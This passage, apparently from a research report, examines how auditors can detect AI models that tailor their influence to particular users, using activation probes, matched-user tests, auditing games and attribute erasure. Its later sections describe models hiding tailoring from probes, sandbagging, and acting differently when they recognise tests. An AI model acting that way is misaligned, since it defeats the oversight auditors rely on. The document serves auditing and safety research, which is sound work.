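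If a researcher keeps the conversations and the exact version of the model, she can recompute every activation and later try another layer or another kind of probe, which she cannot do with only the original probe's readings. But real users rarely ask identical questions, so even complete logs may not contain two answers to the same question for her to compare.

A probe of the wrong class can also look like a partial success. The linear probe that classified Othello squares as black, white or empty was correct about three-quarters of the time, well above the 46% expected by chance. But Garg found that recording which player placed each disc, and ignoring flips, gives 80%. An auditor who had computed this baseline would have known that the probe's accuracy revealed nothing about how the model tracks flips.

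A probe can also become unreliable as a conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The probe still classified basic science questions correctly, but on questions about the conversation's topic it scored non-factual answers as more factual than factual ones. This happened even though they had trained the probe to stay accurate when the model was told to answer everything with its opposite.

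Those conversations were unusual, and factuality is not a user attribute. *Don't Ask* (2026) found more stable readings with probes for four of the model's own states, such as interest and focus. After the first turn, the probes still separated high from low levels in all 32 combinations of model and state, though they became somewhat less sensitive for two states. An auditor should still test a user probe on late turns, and on the subject under discussion, before trusting it there.

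### Probes that go stale

Developers often update a model without updating its probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how this affects linear probes on two small open models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that call for a refusal. Duan froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways and measured the change in AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

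Fine-tuning degraded the probes much more often than quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision. Quantisation lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast.

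The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace narrow features close to the surface of the text more easily than broad ones such as harmfulness. Some user attributes may be similarly fragile if small details of wording carry them, though Duan did not test any.

In most cases the information had survived the update. In a sample of 42 tests, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also ran unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half the loss or reached an AUC above 0.70. A stale probe often takes little work to fix once someone notices it, but the failure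 is "invisible without remeasurement".

A probe can keep working after a model is updated. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC on two successors of each of four base models, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. This is partly because a probe that points 35 degrees away from the new direction still captures cos 35° ≈ 82% of the difference between harmful and other requests.

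### Why silence after training is ambiguous

Suppose a probe for "this answer is tailored" raises an alarm in 9% of conversations before a round of training and 1% afterwards. If we ignore false alarms,

alarm rate = share of tailored answers × share of those that the probe catches

Before training, the model may have tailored 10% of its answers and the probe may have caught 90% of those, for an alarm rate of 9%. If the alarm rate falls to about 1% after training, the model may now tailor only 1.1% of its answers, with 90% still caught. Or it may still tailor 10%, with the probe catching only one in ten. The alarm rate alone cannot separate these cases because it depends on both how often the model tailors its answers and how often the probe catches the tailoring.

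If the probe now misses more, the model may be concealing the information, or the probe may just be out of date. Duan's results show that ordinary fine-tuning, with no pressure against the probe, often causes large drops in detection, so a drop is weak evidence that training taught the model to hide anything. A new probe that works does not settle the question either, because it could find the information in both cases, at least under some forms of concealment.

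The users may also have changed. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on data that revealed less about a hidden quantity. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about as much of the headroom as before (78%, then 82%). The lower score therefore did not show that the network's internal representation had become worse. Similarly, if a redesigned app leads people to write shorter messages, an age probe will become less accurate even if the model treats everyone as it did before.

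One way to separate a changed model from a changed probe is to test both probes on both models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) did this after fine-tuning a model to adopt 30 personas, using probes for whether statements are true. These are the average scores:

| | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

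With either probe, the score falls by about 0.3 when the model changes, so the fall is not caused by using an old probe. But replacing the original model and probe together would have shown a fall of 0.72, more than half of it from the change of probe, even though the two probes' directions were nearly identical (cosine about 0.97). An auditor who retrains her probe after every update and compares the readings over time could easily mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

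Results from new probes on an updated model need to be checked against the model's answers, because the probes alone can't show whether it still tailors its advice by age. If a new age probe works, the model may still be tailoring its advice, or it may have stopped but kept the information about age, which is in the text anyway. If every new probe fails, the information may be in a form that none of them can detect.

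### What test accuracy leaves out

A probe's accuracy on labelled conversations measures how well it predicts the labels in similar conversations. A user probe's labels describe the user, not whether the advice was tailored. An age probe can therefore reach 98% accuracy and detect no tailoring if the model tailors its advice to something other than age.

Real conversations also differ from test conversations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections. The researchers then replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers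 rephrased these requests, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had largely learned how people phrase harmful requests in those datasets.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a less negative result. Its probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts.

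Probes for an attribute of the writer show a similar weakness. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that estimate how well people write in a language they are learning. The probes' average agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of texts to 0.379 on new ones, where they barely beat a simple baseline. The probes seemed to rely on the topic and language of the text.

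Simulated users' messages carry traces of the model that wrote them. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), two models trained on different collections of real conversations played the user, with the same aims and the same assistant. A classifier trained only on the real conversations could tell which model had produced a simulated conversation in 59% to 75% of cases, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on simulated users can also learn these traces, which would be missing when real people write.

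Test accuracy is even less informative when the harm is rare. Suppose the model tailors its advice to 2% of users, and the probe catches 95% of those cases but also flags 5% of the other users. The probe is 95% accurate on a balanced test set, but only 28% of its alarms in deployment are correct. The auditor would probably raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the probe would then miss more real cases.

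At such a strict threshold, a small loss of AUC can mean many more missed cases. Duan's harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUC across all updates, but with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The threshold may also need adjusting, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. If the threshold is too high for real users, the probe will not raise an alarm even though it still ranks the conversations correctly.

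## Comparing the answers given to matched users

If a model gives every user the same mix of answers to a question, it is not tailoring its influence, whatever its activations contain. An auditor can therefore ignore the activations and compare the answers. This comparison uses no probe, so a nonlinear encoding or an out-of-date probe can't distort it. It also covers the whole product, including any second model that picks among candidate replies, but it requires many answers because a model rarely answers the same question the same way twice.

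### The test step by step

1. **Choose the attributes and questions.** For most questions, the attribute should make no difference to a good answer. At least one should be a harmless question on which the auditor expects the model to adapt, to check that the test can detect tailoring at all.
2. **Build matched users.** They ask the same question and differ only in the attribute. The model can learn the attribute from a stated fact, a name, a stored profile or an earlier conversation.
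3. **Sample many answers for each user**, each in a new conversation with the product's usual settings.
4. **Score the answers** without knowing which user received which.
5. **Compare the variation** between users with the variation between repeated answers to one user.

The scores should cover each answer's stance, arguments, tone and omission of relevant facts. A second language model usually does the scoring. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for such a grader, which compares an answer with one the model gives when the conversation contains no signs of the user's identity. The grader scores only how much the two answers differ in substance, and statistical analysis accounts for chance. It ignores tone, which an auditor of influence should score separately. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), a Claude model of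 the time used condescending language, including imitation dialect, in 43.74% of its answers to users whose biographies described them as less educated, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

For the comparison in step 5, suppose 100 users each ask the same question in ten new conversations, and the grader scores the stance of each answer from 0 to 10. Chance alone makes the users' average scores differ a little. The variance that comes from the users themselves is

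σ²_user = Var(user averages) − σ²_repeat / m

where σ²_repeat is the variance among repeated answers to one user, and m is the number of answers per user. If σ²_repeat is 2.25, the averages would have a variance of 0.225 even if the model ignored the user. If the auditor measures 0.625, the remaining 0.4 comes from the users, which is a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. She doesn't need to know which attribute is responsible.

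### How many answers the auditor needs

Suppose an auditor checks n independent pairs of matched users for a difference, such as a warning that only one user in the pair receives, and finds none. If a share p of all pairs had this difference, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so she can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n. After 300 pairs without a difference, the true share could still be about 1%.

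The same formula shows how many random users she needs for a 95% chance of including at least one whom the model targets:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the model targets 2% of users, as in one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, an auditor needs to sample 149 users at random for a 95% chance of including at least one targeted user. If it targets 0.1%, she needs 2,995. To detect the tailoring, she also has to compare the targeted user's answers with a matched user's.

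A shift in how often the model recommends something takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, she needs roughly this many answers per group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% requires about 9,800 answers per group. A shift half that size, one percentage point, requires four times as many, or about 39,200.

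Tailored influence is much easier to detect when the auditor knows whom the model targets. Suppose a model recommends a policy to all of the 2% of its users who are lonely, but to only half of the others. This raises the overall rate by only one percentage point, so an auditor comparing a random sample of all users with a sample of users who aren't lonely would need about 39,000 answers from each to detect the difference. If she compared lonely users directly with the others, a dozen answers from each group would be enough.

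These figures assume independent answers. An auditor may learn nothing about how the model discusses pensions from ten thousand answers to one question about inheritance tax. Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. With 20 attributes and 50 questions, an auditor makes 1,000 comparisons, and about 50 of them will look significant at the 5% level even if the model's answers don't depend on the user.

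### Showing that a difference is small

Suppose the auditor collects 400 answers per group and finds recommendation rates of 50% and 52%. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the model treats both groups alike, as a developer might claim. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 points, so the data are also compatible with a large shift. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect anything.

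Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the auditor fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that she would consider too large. She then starts from the hypothesis that the true difference Δ is at least that large, and tries to reject it:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ against H₁: |Δ| < δ

The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for each group, to reject a difference of δ or more in that group's favour. With both tests at the 5% level, the model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing this interval with the margin δ, which lets readers see how much the verdict depends on it.

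In the example, the 90% interval runs from −3.8 to 7.8 points, so the model fails with a margin of two points and would also fail with a margin of five. Instead of a pass or fail, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data support, which here would be 7.8 points. Even if the model ignored the attribute completely, the auditor would need about 10,700 answers per group for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below two points. If the true difference were one point, she would need about 31,000.

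*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that this is the right standard for regulators because it requires a firm to provide evidence that its model complies. Collecting more data helps a firm whose model is fair, whereas under an ordinary significance test a firm can pass by collecting too little.

The auditor can't use statistics to determine the right margin, however. If 50 million people ask a question, a shift of one percentage point changes the recommendation for 500,000 of them. The model that targets lonely users would pass the test with a two-point margin over the whole population, so the auditor has to test each group she wants to protect separately.

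### Swapping the user's name

OpenAI ran a large matched-user test on its own models, described in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT subscribers and generated new answers to them under different user names, which they supplied through ChatGPT's memory feature or its custom instructions. The names suggested a gender and, in some comparisons, one of four racial groups. The researchers then used GPT-4o to judge pairs of answers, for instance whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype.

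Random variation can look like a stereotype. If a model suggests teaching and engineering projects equally often, whatever the user's name, 25% of answer pairs will match the stereotype and 25% will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of matching ones, which gives zero in this example. They also had GPT-4o compare the answers without seeing which name had received which. When it was shown the names, it flagged almost any difference as harmful, and often flagged the same pair again after they swapped the names.

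On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The answers showed no significant differences in quality. GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with human ratings for gender (correlation of 0.86) but poorly for comparisons between Hispanic and white names (0.34).

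This is good evidence that names alone rarely triggered harmful gender stereotypes in those models. It is weaker evidence about tailoring in general, because ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of chats, and a name reveals little about a person's loneliness or politics. In the experiment with hedged and direct requests, the answers varied with the wording but not with the name. Across tasks, stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions.

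### One attribute, several cues

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) measured how much an audit's result depends on which cue it uses to signal a user's age, gender or race. They tested names and explicit statements, placed either in the developer's instructions or in the user's message, and conversation histories, some from real people and some written by language models. Seven models gave about 10.5 million answers to requests for advice, judgements and political writing.

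The researchers tested each cue on 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the developer's instructions produced significant differences between groups in one combination, real conversation histories in nine, and an explicit statement in the user's message in 20. Other cues led to the same differences in only two of the nine combinations where conversation histories did. On two tasks, the gap between Black and white users tended to reverse when users stated their race instead of revealing it through a conversation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds similar inconsistencies in health, salary and legal advice.

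Yan and colleagues distinguish explicit audits, which state who the user is, from implicit audits, which vary only cues that correlate with identity. An auditor who relies on prompts that say "I am 71" may find tailoring that most 71-year-olds never encounter and miss the tailoring they do encounter.

### Real conversations before the same question

Some auditors use real people's conversations instead of inventing cues. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 conversations from people who had described themselves in a survey and added the same questions to the end of each. They tested a Llama 3 model and a Qwen3 model on medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. In some of these areas, the models gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions.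 On factual questions about politically charged topics, older users got more conservative answers.

These figures count the questions with any significant difference but don't measure the size of the differences. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show.

Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the test with three open models and measured how much the answers differed. Even the most dissimilar groups got different answers to at most two of 50 questions, and their average salary recommendations differed by at most $883. But the recommendations for two individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain that gap.

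The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the salary advice better than any demographic attribute. Models recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about job hunting. Young people discuss job hunting more often, which partly explains why they got slightly lower recommendations. An auditor who checked only age, gender and ethnicity would have found small differences and missed the main influence on the advice. The variance calculation above would have shown that something about the conversations mattered. But the researchers attached the questions to unrelated conversations, so the effect may differ when people raise the subject of salary themselves.

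### Political advice over several turns

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested political tailoring in longer conversations. A scripted user chatted with the assistant for seven messages and revealed a political view, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda registered the design in advance and ran 7,500 such conversations with six systems, 50 for each combination of system, topic and type of user. Two language models scored each answer, counting it as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing a view.

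On abortion, the users ranged in five steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and the stance scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Refusals | Shift in stance per step toward the liberal end | Answers behind the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 649 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 135 |
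| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | 0 |

GPT-5.5's average stance ranged from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for strongly liberal ones. Claude's answers varied between users mainly in how often they took a position, which they did 35% of the time for strongly conservative users and 3% of the time for everyone else. An auditor who discarded refusals, or scored them as moderate, would have missed this difference.

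Gemma refused in all 900 of its answers, but these came from only 300 conversations, so by the 3/n rule it could still take a position in up to 1% of such conversations. Gemma had, however, tailored its replies before the user asked the question. On the same scale, where 5 is neutral, its replies to a strongly liberal user's own statements reached 7.03. At that stage, DeepSeek and Mistral leaned toward the user's side with both liberal and conservative users. Scoring only the final answers would have missed these differences.

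Timoneda also asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, as a harmless control. All six systems tended to agree with the user, so the test could detect tailoring. On climate change, four systems gave almost the same answer to everyone, while Grok moved toward sceptics' views and Gemma often declined to answer sceptics. When the abortion conversations turned to gun control, which the user had not mentioned, only Grok's stance followed the user's view on abortion. This suggests Grok had inferred something more general about the user's politics.

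The results also apply only to the versions tested. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the average stance on abortion hardly changed (from 5.10 to 4.72, with refusals scored as 5). But Grok 3 agreed with users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives.

Other audits suggest further cues to vary. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries, and found that the models' stances shifted with the user's choice of terms and premises as well as with stated ideology. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that even a standard audit question may lead the model to infer that a certain kind of person is asking. An auditor should therefore compare the answers given to different users, and not treat an answer given without a persona as neutral.

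### Scripts, simulators and real people

Matched conversations diverge after the first reply, because what a person writes next depends on the answer they got. Eloundou and colleagues used only opening messages partly for this reason. Timoneda used scripts to keep the user's side identical, but a scripted user can't raise a new objection. Tailoring by trial and error, in which a model drops the arguments a user resists, would therefore be hard to detect with a script.

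A language model playing the user can object to what the audited model says, but then the two conversations diverge. The auditor therefore has to compare whole conversations, for instance by which arguments the audited model used, and count each conversation as one observation, however many replies it contains.

Simulated users may also be too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service assistants completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered information, cooperated when the assistant made mistakes and never showed real frustration. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations as a group, because each simulated conversation may look realistic by itself even if the whole collection does not. *SimulatorArena*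 (2025), however, finds that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants.

Testing for tailored influence probably requires more realism than testing whether an assistant is useful. If a simulated user accepts the first argument, the model doesn't need to produce a better one. A simulated user who states her loneliness in a tidy sentence may also lack the cues a lonely person would give, and the model might detect that it is being tested. Real conversations avoid some of these problems, but an auditor needs people's consent to use them and has little control over how the groups differ.

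### When a difference is legitimate

A matched-user test can show that answers differ, but not that they should be the same. Weeber and colleagues give the example of extreme tiredness and nausea, which is not an emergency for most men but can be a sign of a heart attack in women. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor confirm that the right advice in their medical questions did not depend on demographics, so any difference in the answers is suspicious. However, this restricts the test to questions of that kind.

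Political advice has no expert who can judge whether a difference between answers is warranted, as a doctor can for medical advice. A 71-year-old who asks about inheritance tax may reasonably want to hear more about estates than a 25-year-old does, but that emphasis may also make her more likely to oppose the tax. None of these audits swapped answers between real readers, so they can't show whether such an emphasis influences anyone.

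## Telling an untailored model from one that hides its tailoring

Suppose an auditor tests two models that give political advice. The first gives every user the same mix of answers. The second gives lonely people more emotional arguments, but it encodes their loneliness in a form her probe misses, and it returns to standard answers when a conversation looks like a test. Her probe finds nothing in either model, and both models treat her matched users equally. To tell the models apart, she needs evidence that would probably differ if one of them were hiding its tailoring.

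### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result means little if the method would have missed the tailoring anyway. Let h be the probability, before the audit, that a model hides tailored influence. The method's sensitivity s is the share of such models that it catches, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless models that it flags. If the model passes, Bayes' theorem gives

P(hidden tailoring | pass) = h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

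Suppose 100 of 1,000 models hide tailoring, and an audit wrongly flags 5% of the 900 harmless ones, so 855 of them pass. If the audit catches 60% of the models that hide tailoring, the other 40 also pass, and a model that passes has a 40 in 895 chance (about 4.5%) of hiding tailoring. If the audit catches only 10%, that chance is 90 in 945 (about 9.5%), barely lower than the 10% chance before the audit.

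| Share of concealed cases the method catches | Probability of hidden tailoring after a pass | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

To lower the probability below 1% with a single pass, the auditor needs a method that catches more than 91% of concealed cases. False alarms also make a pass weaker evidence. If the method that catches 60% also flagged half of all harmless models, a pass would lower the probability only to 8.2%, because harmless models would pass less often.

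Two different methods that each catch 60% would together lower the probability to 1.9%, provided they miss different models. Two linear probes on the same layer probably miss many of the same models, so the second would add much less.

This calculation must use the sensitivity to concealed tailoring, because a probe that detects 95% of the tailoring nobody tried to hide might detect very little of what remains after a model is trained against that probe.

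### Models that recognise tests

The behavioural comparison can also miss tailoring if a model treats test users and real users differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which, using the questions that worked best for each model. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

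An AUC of 0.89 corresponds to sorting about 81% of tests and 81% of real conversations correctly, if the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width. A model that tailored only when it judged a conversation to be real would still tailor in about 19% of tests, so a matched-user test would show about a quarter of the real effect. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the auditor would need about 17 times as many as if the test showed the full effect. A more cautious model could hide better by tailoring in just 1% of tests, and it could still tailor in about 28% of real conversations.

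These figures apply only if the model acts on what it can recognise, which *EvalDetectBench* did not test. The evidence that models do this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1% between contexts in how often they complied with requests. It also cites work in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against recognising tests, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave. The blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens had a similar result.

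Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough, because what the model learned about evaluations in training may make it act more safely even when it never mentions them (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026).

One countermeasure is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, then repeat the matched-user test. The same paper describes a model trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. Steering it toward "deployment" made it do this less often. If such steering made differences between matched users appear, that would be strong evidence of concealment. Finding no differences would be weaker evidence against concealment, because the model might represent being tested in a form that the steering missed.

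### Searching for planted tailoring

To learn a method's sensitivity, somebody has to hide tailoring on purpose and see whether auditors find it. A reasonable design has five steps:

1. A separate team trains copies of the model to tailor their advice, varying the attribute, the share of users affected and the training method. Some copies also undergo training against the auditors' probes.
2. The team makes decoys by giving other copies harmless new habits, and leaves some copies unaltered.
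3. The team checks that the planted tailoring really occurs.
4. The auditors examine every copy without knowing which is which, using the same methods and the same amount of time as in a real audit.
5. The share of tailoring copies they flag estimates the sensitivity, and the share of other copies they flag estimates the false-alarm rate.

Nobody seems to have run this test with tailored political advice, but researchers have audited models for other hidden behaviours. In 2025, Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this, and three of four blinded human teams found the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and extends the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or a wish for users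 to become emotionally attached.

Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so an AI agent investigated instead. It talked to a model, in some runs with one extra tool, and then listed ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, which made the model continue many pieces of raw text.

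Results depended heavily on how the model had been trained. When it was trained on documents describing the behaviour and then mildly trained against confessing, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged across tools. When it was trained on example conversations and more strongly trained against confessing, the average fell to 22.2%. With the 10% prior and 5% false-alarm rate above, a pass would lower the probability of hidden tailoring to 5.4% in the first case and 8.3% in the second.

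Tools that read or changed activations raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse, partly because an agent can have good evidence and still not guess what it means.

In one of the 14 behaviours, a simple case of tailoring, the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the tools that use activations helped. A tool that made the model write the *user's* next message worked far better. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. But the invented users came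 from the model's training data. A model that had learned from millions of ordinary ratings to flatter lonely people might not produce such an obvious clue.

*AuditBench* cannot supply a false-alarm rate, because every model in it had something to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models in a blind audit for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests. Their auditors had 160 person-hours to classify five models. They caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three harmless ones, which had odd but irrelevant behaviors. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they went from one correct classification to two. Taylor and colleagues stress that five models and one team of auditors are too few to give reliable detection rates.

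A small number of planted cases would also limit an audit for tailoring. If auditors found six of ten planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would run from 26% to 88%. If a model then passed the audit, the probability that it hid tailoring could be from 1.4% to 7.9%.

### A copy that hides less well

Another approach is to train a second model to imitate the suspect one, then question the copy. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Prasanna, Tay and Westover trained an ordinary Llama model to imitate the answers that *AuditBench* models gave to everyday requests. When pressed directly, the originals disclosed their hidden behaviour in 22% of answers on average and the copies in 65%, with each copy measured at the point in training when it disclosed the behaviour most often. A blind AI auditor that read three answers identified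 at least the topic of the behaviour in 38% of attempts with the originals and 78% with the copies.

The copies confessed about as often when the researchers removed every training example that showed the behaviour, so they were not simply repeating what they had seen in those examples. One of the original models becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Its copies were trained only on single replies, which could not show this escalation, yet they described it in more than 80% of answers.

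The gains had two limits that matter for tailoring. They mostly disappeared when the copy came from a different base model or when the original seemed to have lost the ability to report on its own behaviour. A model with cue-driven tailoring may never have had that ability. If it has only learned to associate "maybe" with plainer words, a copy would have no hidden knowledge of the tailoring to report.

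A model can also confess to a behaviour it was never trained to have. In a copy of a model with no planted behaviour, up to 16.5% of answers matched the description of a model with a hidden goal of making users attached to it. For most other behaviours, the figure was at most 1.5%. An auditor looking for emotional manipulation would therefore need a control like this before taking a confession seriously.

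### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 test models with the models they came from. Differences in activations revealed the purpose of the extra training, even on unrelated text. The paper describes these traces as artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many goals and leaves weaker, more scattered traces. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour.

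Simple behaviours may be even easier to detect. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), a comparison with other models exposed three planted objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert. The features that stood out referred to the dessert by name. A tendency to choose arguments that suit the listener may be harder to detect because no particular name identifies it.

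Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model directly on a hidden policy may instead make the policy harder to find than one that arose by accident, because the model never has to reason about it in writing. A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unaltered model. In the other six, there may have been little for an auditor to find. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), earlier studies checked whether the behaviour appeared but rarely checked much else, such as whether the model's activations still looked natural.

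The most realistic planted cases would probably come from the process that auditors worry about. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings learned to exploit gullible users without being shown how. A team could train test models in the same way, with different simulated users, and let each develop its own form of tailoring. It could also borrow a design from *CleanScore* (2026), which audits whether models have already seen the questions in a benchmark. To measure what its audit misses, *CleanScore* trained models on 100 of the 200 audited questions and kept the other 100 as controls. Similarly, a test model could tailor its advice to ten of 20 user groups. Auditors would then have to identify those ten, and any untargeted groups they named would be false alarms.

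### Erasing an attribute

If an auditor has found that a model responds differently to matched users, she can try to find the source of the difference by removing an attribute from the activations and asking again. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* for properties such as a word's part of speech. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

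The original method deleted one probe's direction after another. *LEACE* (2023) replaces this with a formula. It proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation, so the eraser only has to make the averages equal. For an attribute with two values, it changes the activation h to

h′ = h − W⁺[(u · z)u], where z = W(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated, and W⁺ undoes this. The unit vector u points from one group's average to the other's after the rescaling. The formula removes each activation's component along u. Of all the linear edits that make the two groups' averages equal, this one changes the activations least.

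Erasing the attribute from one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recover it from other positions in the text. *LEACE* therefore erases it from every layer in order, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have changed. It also erases random directions as a control. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, removing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, which would have overstated the importance of part of speech.

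To test for tailoring, the auditor would compare the gap between the answers given to old and young users before the erasure, after it, and after a random erasure of the same size. If only erasing age closes the gap, the gap probably depended on linearly encoded age information. If the gap remains after age is erased, the answers depend on the user in some other way. In the exclusive-or example, left-leaning and right-leaning users already have the same average activations, so the eraser would change nothing and the model could go on tailoring.

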